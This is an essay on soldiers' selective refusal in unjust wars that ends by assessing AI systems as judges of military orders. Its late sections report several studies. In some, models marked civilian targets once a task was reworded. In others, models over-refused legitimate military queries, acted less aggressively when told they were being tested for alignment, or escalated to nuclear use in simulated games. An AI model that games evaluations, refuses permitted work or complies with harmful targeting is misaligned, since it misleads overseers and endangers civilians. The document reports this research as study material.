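Renzo suggests another test for conflicts of duty, asking who could fairly complain about the decision. He thinks that once a soldier is justifiably confident that his war is unjust, his fellow citizens cannot complain if he refuses, but his victims can complain if he fights. Even when Renzo thinks a doubtful soldier was right to obey, he says it makes sense for the soldier to apologise to his victims, and that he may owe them compensation. So the foreign victims keep a moral claim against the soldier even when, on Renzo's view, he was right to fight.

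### Unjust wars that are less wrong to join

How wrong it is to fight depends partly on why the war is unjust. A war can be unjust because it kills too many people, or because its leaders have bad motives or could have used the money better. In *Unjust Wars Worth Fighting For*, which pays particular attention to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tadros (2016) argues that a soldier may sometimes join such a war even if its leaders were wrong to start it.

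In one of his examples, Harry is trying to kill James, and Debbie attacks Harry only because she hates him. If helping Debbie is the only way to save James, a bystander may help her despite her motive. Similarly, a soldier might join a war that his government is fighting for oil if the war would stop mass killing and he fights in order to stop it.

Tadros also thinks humanitarian wars are often unjust because the same money could save more lives in other ways. He cites an estimate that medical aid is about 3,000 times as cost-effective as military intervention at saving lives. But a soldier who refuses to fight does not move the war budget to medical aid. If the war would do enough good to justify the deaths it causes, W may be small for him, even though his government should have spent the money differently.

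A war that kills too many people is a harder case. Tadros argues that once such a war has begun, one soldier usually cannot stop it or prevent his side from winning, but he may help end it sooner by fighting. A critic could object that some of the people he kills would have lived if he had stayed home. Tadros answers that each extra soldier may have improved everyone's chances of survival beforehand, including those of the people he later killed.

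This argument works only if the soldier's side is likely to win and a quick victory would be better than a long war. It does not justify helping to conquer a harmless neighbour, where a quick victory might leave the population under a brutal occupation. A soldier should also rely on it cautiously, since a government can easily promise a short war and be wrong.

In rare cases, W may be negative, meaning that fighting in an unjust war is better than refusing. Renzo imagines a state that will not stop an unjust war because it sincerely believes the war is just. The state's defeat would destabilise a region and kill far more innocent people than the war itself. He thinks its citizens should then fight, but to prevent those deaths rather than because the state ordered them to.

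### When refusing wrongly is worse

The considerations push the ratio R/W in different directions:

| Consideration | Usual effect on R/W |
|---|---|
| Killing is worse than failing to save | Lowers it |
| The soldier believes the people he kills are not innocent | Raises it somewhat |
| Another soldier will take his place | Lowers it |
| Nobody can take his place | Moves it towards the ratio of the harms |
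| He has special duties to the people he would abandon | Raises it |
| Defeat would mean mass killing | Raises it, often greatly |
| Foreign victims never accepted his government's authority | Rules out one reason for raising it |
| The war is unjust only because of its leaders' motives or better uses for the money | Raises it |

For an ordinary soldier who can refuse before deployment to a distant war of choice, refusing wrongly is probably a less serious mistake than fighting wrongly, which puts R/W below 1. By fighting, he would risk killing people who owe his government nothing, while his own family is safe and another soldier can go instead. If he used Lazar's weights for strangers and compared one life with one life, R/W would be 0.21, and he should refuse if he saw more than about a 17% chance that the war was unjust.

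A soldier could think refusing wrongly was the worse mistake and still have reason to refuse such wars. In the invented example that separates out clear invasions, about 78% of the remaining orders are unjust. If he judges wars as well as before, he does better to refuse all of those orders than to follow his own judgment, unless R/W is above about 3.1.

Refusing wrongly is most likely to be the worse mistake when an invader threatens mass killing or brutal rule and the army is short of soldiers. A soldier who refuses would then abandon people he promised to protect, and there may be nobody to replace him. As the earlier invasion example showed, obedience can be the better policy in a defensive war even if fighting wrongly is the worse mistake.

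Humanitarian interventions fall in between. The soldier usually has no special duty to the people in danger, but refusing to help stop a massacre does great harm if few other troops are available. If several countries have forces ready, his refusal matters much less.

The ratio can also fall during a war. If the enemy retreats and the government orders the soldier to seize foreign territory, his family may no longer need his protection, and the people he would kill may be defending their own homes.

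## What do armies and states lose when soldiers may refuse?

Vitoria feared that a state would fall to its enemies if its subjects refused to fight whenever they had doubts. Whether a public rule allowing refusal would have this effect depends on how many soldiers refuse in each kind of war and how governments behave once they expect refusals.

Suppose an army of 100,000 soldiers judges case by case, with the same invented error rates as before. In a just war, 2,000 soldiers (2%) refuse by mistake. In an unjust war, 15,000 refuse. Most armies could fight a just war without 2,000 soldiers, but would find an unjust war much harder without 15,000. Vitoria's fear is more realistic if soldiers refuse just wars far more often than this, or if the army already has no one to spare.

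### McMahan's reply to Vitoria

McMahan accepts that soldiers who thought it wrong to fight in unjust wars would question more of their orders, and that this could weaken an army fighting a just war. He thinks the most important question is whether they would disobey more often in just wars or in unjust ones. He expects more disobedience in unjust wars, because those give soldiers more visible grounds for doubt.

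He also thinks that people under direct threat tend to fight rather than submit. He describes Israel as more tolerant of conscientious disobedience than most states, at least informally. He argues that Israelis can accept some refusals to patrol the occupied territories because they know that everyone able to fight will do so if an enemy attacks. Events in 2023 fit this view. That July, about 10,000 reservists announced that they would stop volunteering for duty to protest government plans to limit the courts' power. When Hamas attacked on 7 October, the group behind the protest urged its members to report for duty.

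McMahan is less confident about wars to defend an ally or to stop atrocities abroad. A soldier whose own home is safe may pretend to have a moral objection, and a few such pretences can do a lot of damage. Suppose that 5% of the soldiers who would otherwise have served invent an objection, whether or not the war is just. Refusals then rise from 15% to about 19% in unjust wars and from 2% to about 7% in just ones. At the 60% base rate, judgment is then better than deference only if a wrongful refusal is less than about 4.2 times as bad as a wrongful participation, compared with 11.25 times without the pretenders.

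McMahan finds some reassurance in the rules on unlawful orders. A hundred years ago, he says, everyone would have agreed that letting soldiers disobey in combat would fatally undermine the chain of command. American law now requires them to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, and the chain of command has survived. The pacifist philosopher Ryan (2011), in *Democratic Duty and the Moral Dilemmas of Soldiers*, doubts that refusing to fight in an unjust war is similar, because a soldier who rejects an unlawful order can point to official rules that support him but has nothing comparable to show that a war is unjust.

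### What happened when soldiers refused

Ryan also disputes McMahan's claim in an earlier book that clearly just wars usually attract enough volunteers. George Washington's army was short of soldiers from the start, and many left as soon as they could. Abraham Lincoln had the same problem in the American Civil War and resorted to conscription, which led to riots. Even France, which Germany attacked in the First World War, relied on conscription and harsh penalties.

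These examples show that an army can run short of soldiers even when its cause is good. They are much weaker evidence about conscience, since a man can leave a war he believes in because he is hungry, frightened or needed on his farm. Washington and Lincoln also won their wars despite these shortages.

The mutinies of the First World War are a better test. According to Ryan, half of the French army mutinied in 1917 and refused to carry out senseless attacks. But the mutineers were generally still willing to defend their trenches, and France was on the winning side a year later. Russia is a harder case for McMahan, because soldiers' refusals helped bring down the tsar and eventually took the country out of the war. It is open to dispute whether Russia thereby abandoned a just war, and Ryan says that the mutinies of the period had several causes, of which the belief that the war had lost all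 moral purpose was only one.

Refusal also helped to end the Vietnam War, which Ryan considers clearly unjust. He calls the resistance of ordinary soldiers an important factor in the war's end, and cites a 1969 newspaper report that President Nixon feared a "full scale revolt" in the ranks. Vitoria's account leaves out this benefit, which in Vietnam came only after years of killing.

Refusals over Iraq were more isolated and did not stop the war. Ehren Watada's court-martial ended in a mistrial in 2007, and he left the US Army two years later without a conviction. In 2006, a British court-martial sentenced Malcolm Kendall-Smith, an air force doctor, to eight months in prison for refusing to deploy. In Germany, Major Florian Pfaff refused to work on software that he thought might support the war. The army's disciplinary court demoted him, but a higher court overturned the demotion in 2005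 because it accepted his claim of conscience.

Ukraine shows that absences are a poor measure of soldiers' conscience. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian prosecutors have opened well over 100,000 cases of desertion and absence without leave, although the country is defending itself against plain aggression. Exhaustion, fear and long service without relief explain these absences much better than doubts about the cause. Russian courts have convicted thousands of soldiers for similar offences, but low numbers would not show that Russian soldiers approved of the war. Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, notes evidence that Russia has forced many of its soldiers to fight, though nobody knows what share.

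Ukraine's experience still matters for a rule that allows refusal, because an exhausted soldier who now risks prison for leaving his unit could instead claim a moral objection. Officials would then have to decide whether to believe him.

The 2026 war with Iran has produced more evidence about conscience. *As Morale Sags, More Military Service Members Are Having a Crisis* (Mann-Shafir, 2026) reports that the Center on Conscience and War, which helps American service members apply for conscientious-objector status, gained more than 100 new clients between March and May, compared with about 50 in a typical year. Calls to another support group doubled in March and April, and most of the callers asked about conscientious objection. Most of the centre's clients cited the bombing of an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February. The centre's director said that those he had spoken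 to were afraid of killing in a war they did not believe in, and that none had mentioned a fear of dying in one. In August, MS NOW's *BOMBSHELL* (2026) also reported a steep rise in applications for discharge, citing two support groups.

These figures come from organisations that support objectors, and they count people who asked for help rather than people who refused to fight. Applicants also have a reason to stress conscience, because fear would not get them a discharge. Even 100 people would be only about one in 20,000 members of the American armed forces, including reserves. But the real number of objectors to this war could be much higher, because American rules recognise only those who object to all wars, and soldiers who object only to this one have little reason to apply.

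Nearly all of these refusals happened under threat of punishment, so they are a poor guide to what soldiers would do if the law allowed them to refuse. Soldiers who expect prison will usually refuse only if they are very sure. Without that threat, less certain soldiers would refuse too, in just wars as well as unjust ones. In an earlier invented example, soldiers who refused on weaker evidence rejected 40% of unjust wars and 15% of just ones. At that rate, 15,000 soldiers in an army of 100,000 would refuse to fight in a just war, and the army might lose the war as a result.

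### Is obedience valuable even when the government is wrong?

Ryan sets out an argument that many Americans seem to accept when they say they "support the troops" in a war they oppose. A democracy needs an army to protect its people and institutions, and its wars will usually be defensive because the citizens who decide on them also bear the burdens. If soldiers refuse to fight in the occasional unjust war, they may weaken the army that everyone will need for the next just one, so they should fight in both.

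Ryan reasons about a country's wars as a whole the way people reason about individual battles. The Battle of New Orleans took place after Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty, so the men who died there died for nothing. But if soldiers decided for themselves whether each battle was necessary, no army could fight even a just war.

We can add this to the comparison of errors. Let C be the damage that each refusal does to the country's future defence, whether or not the refusal was right. Judgment then beats deference only if

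qh(W − C) > (1 − q)f(R + C).

In the shared example, if R is 5W, judgment does 5W less wrong than deference over 100 orders. It also leads to 9.8 refusals, 9 of them correct. Deference is therefore better if each refusal does more than about 0.51W of damage, roughly half the wrong of fighting in an unjust war. That seems too high for one soldier whom the army can replace, but it is more plausible when many soldiers refuse. Ryan notes that the US military gave up conscription after Vietnam because it was convinced that soldiers' resistance had damaged it generally.

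The argument may appeal largely because it assumes that democracies usually fight just wars. If 20% of a country's wars were unjust, soldiers would do better to use their own judgment than to defer only if R/W were below about 1.9, even if refusals did no damage to future defence. That would be a good reason to obey, but the reason would be the government's record, not any special value in obedience. Ryan doubts that the assumption holds for the United States, where citizens no longer bear the full burden of war.

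McMahan objects to the argument because he thinks that if a country's institutions go wrong and start an unjust war, the country that benefits from those institutions should suffer the harm, not the people it attacks. Ryan largely agrees, but thinks it is also unfair to expect a soldier to refuse and then imprison him for it. Ryan concludes that war puts soldiers in a contradiction that no rule can fully remove.

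Renzo defends a narrower duty to obey. He argues that people need a common authority to settle their disputes, or they would be exposed to one another's violence. An authority could not settle disputes if its orders bound only people who had first checked that the orders were correct. He compares an order to a promise to turn on a neighbour's garden sprinklers. The promise is binding even though the switch might, unknown to anyone, electrocute someone. If the promiser discovers the danger, a more important duty overrides the promise.

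Renzo's duty applies only if the state is at least minimally just and honestly believes in its cause, so a government that knowingly starts an unjust war creates no such duty. But soldiers often cannot tell an honest mistake from a lie, so the honesty condition may not help them much when they receive an order to fight.

In a symposium in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2025), Thomas Christiano asked why a state should have any authority to order an unjust war, even by mistake. Renzo replied that without that authority, soldiers would have to judge every war before they knew whether they were bound to fight, which would defeat the purpose of having an authority. Christiano acknowledged a related problem, that if too many people too often thought their government was wrong, it might be unable to fight just wars.

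Christiano's other objection shows how this could happen. He imagines a democracy that debates whether to attack a neighbour first. The majority thinks a probable future attack is reason enough, while the minority would accept only a near-certain one. After a fair vote, the losers may still be confident in their view and have good reasons for it, so Renzo's rule seems to require them to refuse. If 40% of an army of 100,000 agreed with the minority, 40,000 soldiers would stay home. Christiano thinks they also have a duty to treat their fellow citizens as equals by accepting the result. But the people they would attack had no vote, so he concludes that the soldiers face a real dilemma.

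Kutz has the opposite worry. He thinks soldiers will hardly ever become confident enough to refuse, because governments have an answer to every criticism of their wars. Renzo's rule would then amount to general deference. Both objections depend on how confident soldiers must be to refuse, which Renzo does not specify. The earlier threshold, R/(R + W), is one way to set that level.

Kutz also asks what Jose could say to Hana, a villager whose husband he killed. Jose could hardly tell her that he was justified and that she should complain to his president. Renzo thinks Jose may owe her an apology even if he was right to obey, and compares him to a lorry driver who feels terrible about an accident that was not his fault.

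Estlund partly defends obedience by comparing soldiers to jailers who carry out a court's mistaken verdict. He also imagines a country called Crushia that forces a million soldiers to invade Nukraine. They kill or badly injure 450,000 people, fewer than one for every two invaders. Most of the invaders are not to blame for being there, and at any moment few of them are about to harm anyone. If only preventing death or injury could justify killing them, Nukraine might have to surrender. But most people think it is allowed to fight for its independence. Estlund concludes that considerations other than death and injury can justify killing, and that a legitimate order might be one of them.

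Renzo's reply relies on his point that conquest harms people but disobedience in itself does not. He accepts that a soldier may need a legitimate order before fighting, but does not think the order is a reason to kill. Similarly, in many countries a person must be 18 to drink alcohol, but being 18 is not a reason to drink. If Renzo is right, disobedience counts in the comparison only through its effects, such as the damage to future defence measured by C.

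### How governments respond to a known rule

If soldiers are expected to refuse, their government may be deterred from starting an unjust war, but a hostile neighbour may also be encouraged to attack. McMahan thinks refusals would also threaten a government's standing with its own citizens. But he acknowledges that soldiers in liberal democracies may be more likely to refuse than soldiers elsewhere, which would give an advantage to the states most inclined to fight unjust wars.

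An invented example shows how both effects work. Suppose a government gains 10 units from winning a war and loses 10 from losing it, and attacks only if it expects to gain on average. It may be considering sending its own soldiers into an unjust war, or attacking a country whose soldiers might refuse to defend it.

| Decision | Refusals it expects | Chance of winning | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
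| Start an unjust war with its own soldiers | None | 70% | 4 |
| Start an unjust war with its own soldiers | 15% of its own soldiers | 45% | −1 |
| Attack another country | None | 40% | −2 |
| Attack another country | 2% of the defenders | 41% | −1.8 |
| Attack another country | 15% of the defenders | 55% | 1 |

If soldiers refuse unjust wars often and defensive wars rarely, and everyone knows it, letting them refuse prevents unjust wars without encouraging invasion. But a foreign leader who sees soldiers refuse to fight abroad may wrongly assume that they would also refuse to defend their homes, and discover his mistake only after invading.

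Refusal threatens alliances more than it threatens home defence, because allies' soldiers are not defending their own homes and McMahan's point about people under direct threat does not apply to them. Kutz argues that a small state can deter a large neighbour only if both its own soldiers and its allies' soldiers will reliably follow orders. He thinks alliances would offer weaker guarantees if these soldiers first judged for themselves whether each conflict was just, and points to Ukraine, which had no alliance it could rely on to deter Russia. A country could reduce the problem by asking soldiers whether they are willing to defend an ally before posting them to its border. Those who objected could serve elsewhere, and a potential attacker would have less reason to expect refusals.

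### Why courts have rejected selective refusal

In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a law that exempted people from military service only if they objected to "participation in war in any form". It ruled eight to one against two men, one willing to defend the United States but not to fight in Vietnam, the other a Catholic who relied on the just war tradition. It held that Congress could reasonably fear that exempting people from particular wars would be unfair, because objections to particular wars take many forms, can change with events and are hard to separate from political disagreement. Congress could also fear that officials would favour the applicants who argued best.

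The Israeli case began when David Zonshein, a reserve officer, refused to serve in the West Bank and Gaza Strip. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that a disciplinary hearing gave him 35 days' detention and that he petitioned for a trial before a military tribunal. He and seven other reservists also challenged the defence minister's refusal to exempt them. In *Zonstien v. Judge-Advocate General*, the Supreme Court of Israel (2002) held that exemptions were at the minister's discretion, and Barak (2002) found the minister's decision reasonable given the circumstances, including the security situation. The court was concerned that selective objectors would outnumber pacifists and that other soldiers would feel they carried an unfair share of the danger.

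In *Milo v. Minister of Defense*, a woman sought an exemption from service because she opposed the army's policy in the territories. The Supreme Court of Israel again distinguished unconditional refusal to serve from refusal that depends on certain conditions. The court's summary of the judgment, *Assignments and exemptions from service*, appeals to majority rule and the equal sharing of burdens. The army already exempted many ultra-Orthodox Jews and Arab citizens, which weakened the argument from equality.

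In the shared example, a complete pacifist would refuse all 40 of the just wars, while a soldier who judges case by case would refuse 0.8 of them on average. Yet under these rulings, the law excuses the pacifist and may send the selective objector to prison. An army's need to plan can explain this difference in treatment, but accuracy cannot. Pacifists are few, and an army can usually identify them before a war, whereas selective objectors may appear in large numbers just as the fighting begins.

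### Legal protection and a court to advise soldiers

McMahan thinks the law should protect selective objectors, with some safeguards against false claims. Officials would test whether an objection was sincere, as they have done with pacifists. Even a sincere objector might have to do community service or repay some of the wages he earned during training. A moderate burden would discourage some pretenders while requiring less courage than a prison sentence does. Refusing would still be easier for a soldier with savings than for one with debts.

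Ryan supports selective objection but doubts that it would work well. Most of the soldiers he knew from the Vietnam War decided it was unjust only after they arrived, many of them in the middle of combat. A law that let soldiers refuse only before deployment would not have helped them, and letting soldiers leave during a battle would endanger their comrades. An intermediate rule could let soldiers object at any time but require them to wait until the army could safely withdraw them.

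Someone would also have to decide which objections were plausible. McMahan proposes an international court that would rule on whether particular wars were just. Philosophers and lawyers would first write a clear set of principles for it to apply. The judges would come from different countries and religions, and would not hear cases involving states they had close ties to. The court would aim to give soldiers better advice than they could get from their own governments, and would not punish anyone.

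Governments would probably never agree to an official court of this kind. McMahan notes that the United States, Russia, China and India have not even joined the International Criminal Court, and Kutz thinks powerful states benefit from keeping the law on war ambiguous. McMahan therefore suggests starting with an unofficial court, which could earn trust if its rulings repeatedly matched the view most people reached after each war.

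To be useful, the court would have to rule early, perhaps before it had all the facts, and governments might delay their evidence or keep it secret. McMahan replies that the court would not need to be infallible, only more reliable than a government judging its own war. It could employ experts on each region and revise its rulings as a war changed. Soldiers could also judge from the vote how confident to be in a ruling. Even a soldier who needed strong grounds to refuse might follow a unanimous ruling, but one decided by a single vote would leave him in doubt.

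Suppose the court condemned 80% of unjust wars and 10% of just ones. Over the 100 invented orders, a soldier who followed its rulings would fight in 12 unjust wars instead of 51, and refuse 4 just wars instead of 0.8. If R is 5W, the total cost of his mistakes would fall from 55W to 32W.

That calculation is for one soldier. If the whole army followed the court, nobody would fight in those four just wars, whereas only a few soldiers would refuse to fight in each if they judged for themselves. Ryan also warns that the court could go wrong just as governments do, which would leave soldiers with the same dilemma. A country under attack would probably ignore a mistaken ruling, but an ally deciding whether to send help might follow it.

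McMahan saw another limit to the court's influence. The court could restrain a government only through soldiers who might listen to it, and a government could replace those soldiers with robots. When he wrote, he knew of nobody who claimed that robots could tell just wars from unjust ones better than people.

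## How well do AI systems judge when to help a military?

To compare an AI system with a soldier, we need its values of h, the chance that it refuses to help with an unjust war, and f, the chance that it refuses to help with a just one. A direct test would give a model many orders from both just and unjust wars and count its refusals in each group. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Researchers have instead measured how often language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, refuse military requests, how well they know the rules of war, and how readily they choose force in simulated crises.

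### Refusing a type of request

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a November test of whether commercial models would help find targets. The models marked targets in drone images of a battlefield in eastern Ukraine, though most of the images were computer-generated. They also reported people they saw during a simulated drone survey and marked targets in real satellite images of Minab, including the area around the bombed school. The test covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

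The models rarely refused to identify targets. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reported that about half of them did so immediately. But results varied widely between models, and for the same model between versions of the task. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 selected at least one target 71% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 36% and GPT-6 Astra 6%. When the testers described the task differently, Sonnet's rate rose to 82% and Astra's to 92%. The cases in which a model selected no target may not all be refusals, since the model may have found nothing to mark in the image.

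Vals AI did not ask the models to order strikes, which they typically refuse to do. It also did not measure whether the targets were accurate or lawful, or whether a model could tell which side had a just cause. A drone photograph of a tank in eastern Ukraine looks much the same whether the invading army or the defending army took it. A model that declines all targeting work would decline to mark the tank for either army, without judging the war.

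Such a model refuses just and unjust wars at the same rate, so h equals f and, as with the soldier, following its judgment is never the best policy. If Astra failed to help with 94% of orders in every war, then over the 100 invented orders it would take part in 3.6 unjust wars and refuse 37.6 just ones, which is close to general refusal. At the rate it showed under the other description, which changed the wording but not the war, it would take part in 55.2 unjust wars and refuse 3.2 just ones, which is close to general deference.

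### Refusing legitimate military questions

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring wrongful refusal. The researchers tested 31 public models and three military ones on legitimate military queries developed by veterans of the US Army and special forces, so every refusal counted as a mistake. The worst model refused outright 98.2% of the time, and the rate of evasive answers ranged from zero to 21.3%.

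In the test, "legitimate" describes the question and not the war, so these figures are not values of f. A soldier fighting in an unjust war may still have a legitimate question about how a weapon works. If a model refuses to answer him, the test counts an error, even though the refusal may have kept the model from aiding that war.

Another test, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations. No model refused more than 1.7% of them. Refusal rates are hard to interpret without knowing what the models refused. Here, the researchers had deliberately removed violent content, which probably explains much of the difference from the results above.

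Armies may also want different refusal rates than the public wants. In a document obtained by The Intercept (2026), the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said it had rejected this wording and that the final agreement does not contain it. Even so, a test of a public model may not show how a military version would behave.

### Knowing the rules of war

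The models in ARMOR 2025 answered between 81% and 95% of the questions correctly. One question concerned an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer was that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions. The models did worst on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners. Many of the models tested were small or already old, so newer ones may do better.

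A model can know a rule and still not follow it. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 30 simulated air conflicts with each of three models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In each simulation, copies of one model played six invented countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Drinkall counted strikes on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps, and estimated the harm from past attacks.

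| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | about two thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one sixth | 0.90 |

Strikes on civilian or dual-use targets, such as railways and power plants, were expected to kill an average of 16.5 people each in the early turns and 27.7 in the late ones. Half of the available actions were attacks, which may have encouraged aggression. Drinkall also had no human players for comparison.

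Both tests concern conduct during a war, so neither a high score on the rules nor a low number of civilian strikes would show that a model can recognise an unjust war.

### Taking the authority's side

Refusal can also support an authority instead of resisting it. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models would help people get around rules. They used 1,290 invented requests about rules from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, landlords and employers, and 47 of the requests involved rules set by military commanders. Some rules were just and properly applied. In the other cases, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust, absurd or unfairly applied, or the user had a good reason for an exception.

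The researchers collected answers from 18 model versions from seven families. They had GPT-5.4, which was also one of the models tested, classify whether each answer gave the user practical help. They did not tell it which model had written each answer, and its classifications closely matched those of two human reviewers. The models helped with 4.2% of requests to evade just rules and only 24.6% of requests where breaking the rule was justified. Danger does not fully explain this, since the models still declined 59.6% of the justified requests that did not require knowledge that is dangerous in itself. In more than half of their refusals, the models discussed the reasons against the rule.

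Such a model would therefore probably refuse to give practical help to a soldier who asks how to avoid an unjust deployment, and its refusal would make it easier for the army to keep him in the war.

Helping someone break a rule is loosely comparable to refusing an order, because both go against authority. By this comparison, the models helped break bad rules 24.6% of the time (h) and good rules 4.2% of the time (f), a ratio of about 5.9, compared with 7.5 for the invented soldier. Making a model more willing to disobey does not necessarily make it better at judging when it should. Grok-4 helped with 58% of the justified requests, but also with 33.5% of the requests to evade just rules, a ratio of only 1.7.

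The comparison probably makes the models look better at judging wars than they are, because Pattison and colleagues kept only cases in which a reasonable person would see the injustice immediately. A soldier's hardest decisions concern wars that informed people disagree about.

### Choosing war and escalating

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) told 20 models to act as a national leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. The scenarios covered all 32 combinations of five factors, each either low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The models scored their willingness to start the war from 0 to 100, ten times for each combination.

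The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that they were taking a test of alignment with human values, and every model became less willing. A model that behaves this way could appear to have a higher h in a safety test than it would have in use.

The reasons behind the scores are also a concern. Forcing a policy change is not normally a just cause for war, unless the policy is something like mass killing, which the scenarios did not mention. Without a just cause, good odds of winning cannot make a war just. Yet before Chupilkin added the sentence about testing, the chance of success affected the scores of 17 models more than any other factor. In an earlier paper, *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) ran 640 intervention scenarios 100 times each on GPT-4o mini and similarly found that domestic support and the chance of victory best predicted the model's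 decision to intervene.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) studied how stable such choices are. They turned 151 scenarios by international relations experts into 9,514 questions and asked eight models each question five times. In a crisis, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using either kind of force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

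A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, although real differences in nuclear strategy may justify part of this gap. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of these choices for three models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) compares nine models in a conflict between two fictional countries. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some of the nine recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

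Taking the majority answer from several runs could reduce the random variation, but it would not correct a bias caused by the wording or language of the order.

In Jensen and colleagues' test, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its crisis answers. Nuclear use was far more common in longer games between models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), both sides made nuclear threats or signals in 95% of games, and Claude crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games. Models never chose even symbolic concessions when losing. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) names the Claude version as Sonnet 4, and its opponents included GPT-5.2. The 2% and 86% figures are not directly comparable, because a model in a game has many chances to escalate and faces a rival that may escalate first.

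Whether a country escalates is a poor guide to whether its cause is just. A country under attack may have good reason to escalate, and an aggressor's war is unjust even if the aggressor holds back.

### When nobody agrees on the right answer

Johns and colleagues could mark answers to their questions against military doctrine. Jensen and colleagues did not set correct answers for their crises, partly because experts can disagree sharply about what they should be. A test of whether AI systems can recognise a just cause for war would have the same problem, and its results could depend heavily on who decided which wars had one.

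Suppose a test contains 60 wars labelled unjust and 40 labelled just, and a model refuses to help in 30 of the unjust wars and 6 of the just ones. Its h is 50% and its f is 15%. Now suppose five of those six just wars are disputed, and a different panel of experts labels them unjust. With the same answers, the model's h is then about 54% and its f about 3%, so the ratio of h to f rises from 3.3 to about 19.

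Testing a model only on wars that nearly everyone judges the same way, such as Germany's invasion of Poland, may measure its memory instead of its judgment, because its training data includes historians' verdicts on them. These wars are also easy cases, in which the moderate policies already lead to the same decision.

Testing models on invented wars would avoid the problem of memory. The testers could state who attacked whom, as Sagan and Valentino did with Eastland and Westria, and see whether a model applied a given moral standard consistently. That would test how it reasons from known facts, but soldiers often have most difficulty finding out what the facts are. A fairer test would record a model's judgments at the start of real wars, based only on what was known then, and compare them with expert opinion years later. This would be slow, and experts would still disagree about some wars.

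### Relying on the government's evidence

An AI system can judge only from the information it receives, even if it reads far more than a soldier can. In a military network, much of that information may come from the government that gave the order. Chupilkin's models received their forecasts from unnamed analysts and had no way to check them. A government that wanted a more favourable answer could exaggerate the chance of success and understate civilian deaths.

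For example, suppose that an AI judge with honest evidence would refuse 80% of unjust wars and 5% of just ones. In half of the unjust wars, the government hides or invents enough evidence to make its case look like a typical just one, so the judge refuses only 5% of those. Its overall h falls to 42.5%. If a share d of unjust wars are disguised this well, the general formula is

actual h = (1 − d)h + df.

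Even a perfect judge, with an h of 100% and an f of zero, would then recognise only half of the unjust wars if d were one half. Better reasoning would not help unless it exposed the deception. A model might expose it by noticing contradictions between official documents or comparing them with foreign reports, if it had access to these sources.

It could also follow Grotius and doubt any war without a convincing public justification, though this would raise f where a just cause depends on secret intelligence. A model that receives only a document to translate or a photograph to label may not have enough information to judge the war.

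### What can we assume about h and f?

These results do not support any particular value of h or f for an AI judge. If a model refuses by type of request, it is safest to assume that h and f are about equal, because its rule does not distinguish just wars from unjust ones. If the model tries to judge each war, *Blind Refusal* suggests that h would be somewhat higher than f in obvious cases. It may not be higher in disputed wars or when the government controls the evidence.

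Models are improving quickly, so it is still reasonable to ask what would follow if an AI system became more accurate than a soldier. But its h and f would then be assumptions about a future system, and they should cover the wording, language and evidence it would meet in service. With a 60% base rate and a wrongful refusal five times as bad as wrongful participation, the system would do better than deference only if its h were more than about 3.3 times its f.

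## What changes when every unit relies on copies of one judge?

The calculations so far have mostly been about one judge at a time. But a government needs many soldiers to fight a war, so whether it can fight depends on how many refuse together. A single mistake can stop a whole force of 10,000 units if they all run copies of one AI system, whereas the mistakes of 10,000 soldiers who decide separately may never affect the outcome.

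### Counting wars instead of soldiers

We can compare the two by counting wars instead of individual decisions. Let U be how much worse it is for the force to fight an unjust war than to stay out of it. Let L be how much worse it is for the force to drop out of a just war than to fight it. L is usually far larger than R, the harm from one soldier's wrongful refusal, because L includes all the harm of a defeat and nobody can replace a whole army.

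Suppose the force has 10,000 soldiers and cannot fight if 30% of them (3,000) refuse. Each soldier judges independently, with the shared invented error rates. In a just war, about 200 refuse on average, with a standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) of 14. In an unjust war, about 1,500 refuse on average, with a standard deviation of 36. The 3,000 refusals needed to stop the force are about 42 standard deviations above the unjust-war average, so the force fights all 100 wars, including the 60 unjust ones.

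At this level, case-by-case judgment and general deference give the same result. When soldiers judge for themselves, about 1,500 of them stay out of each unjust war. That matters for what those soldiers do, but the others still attack.

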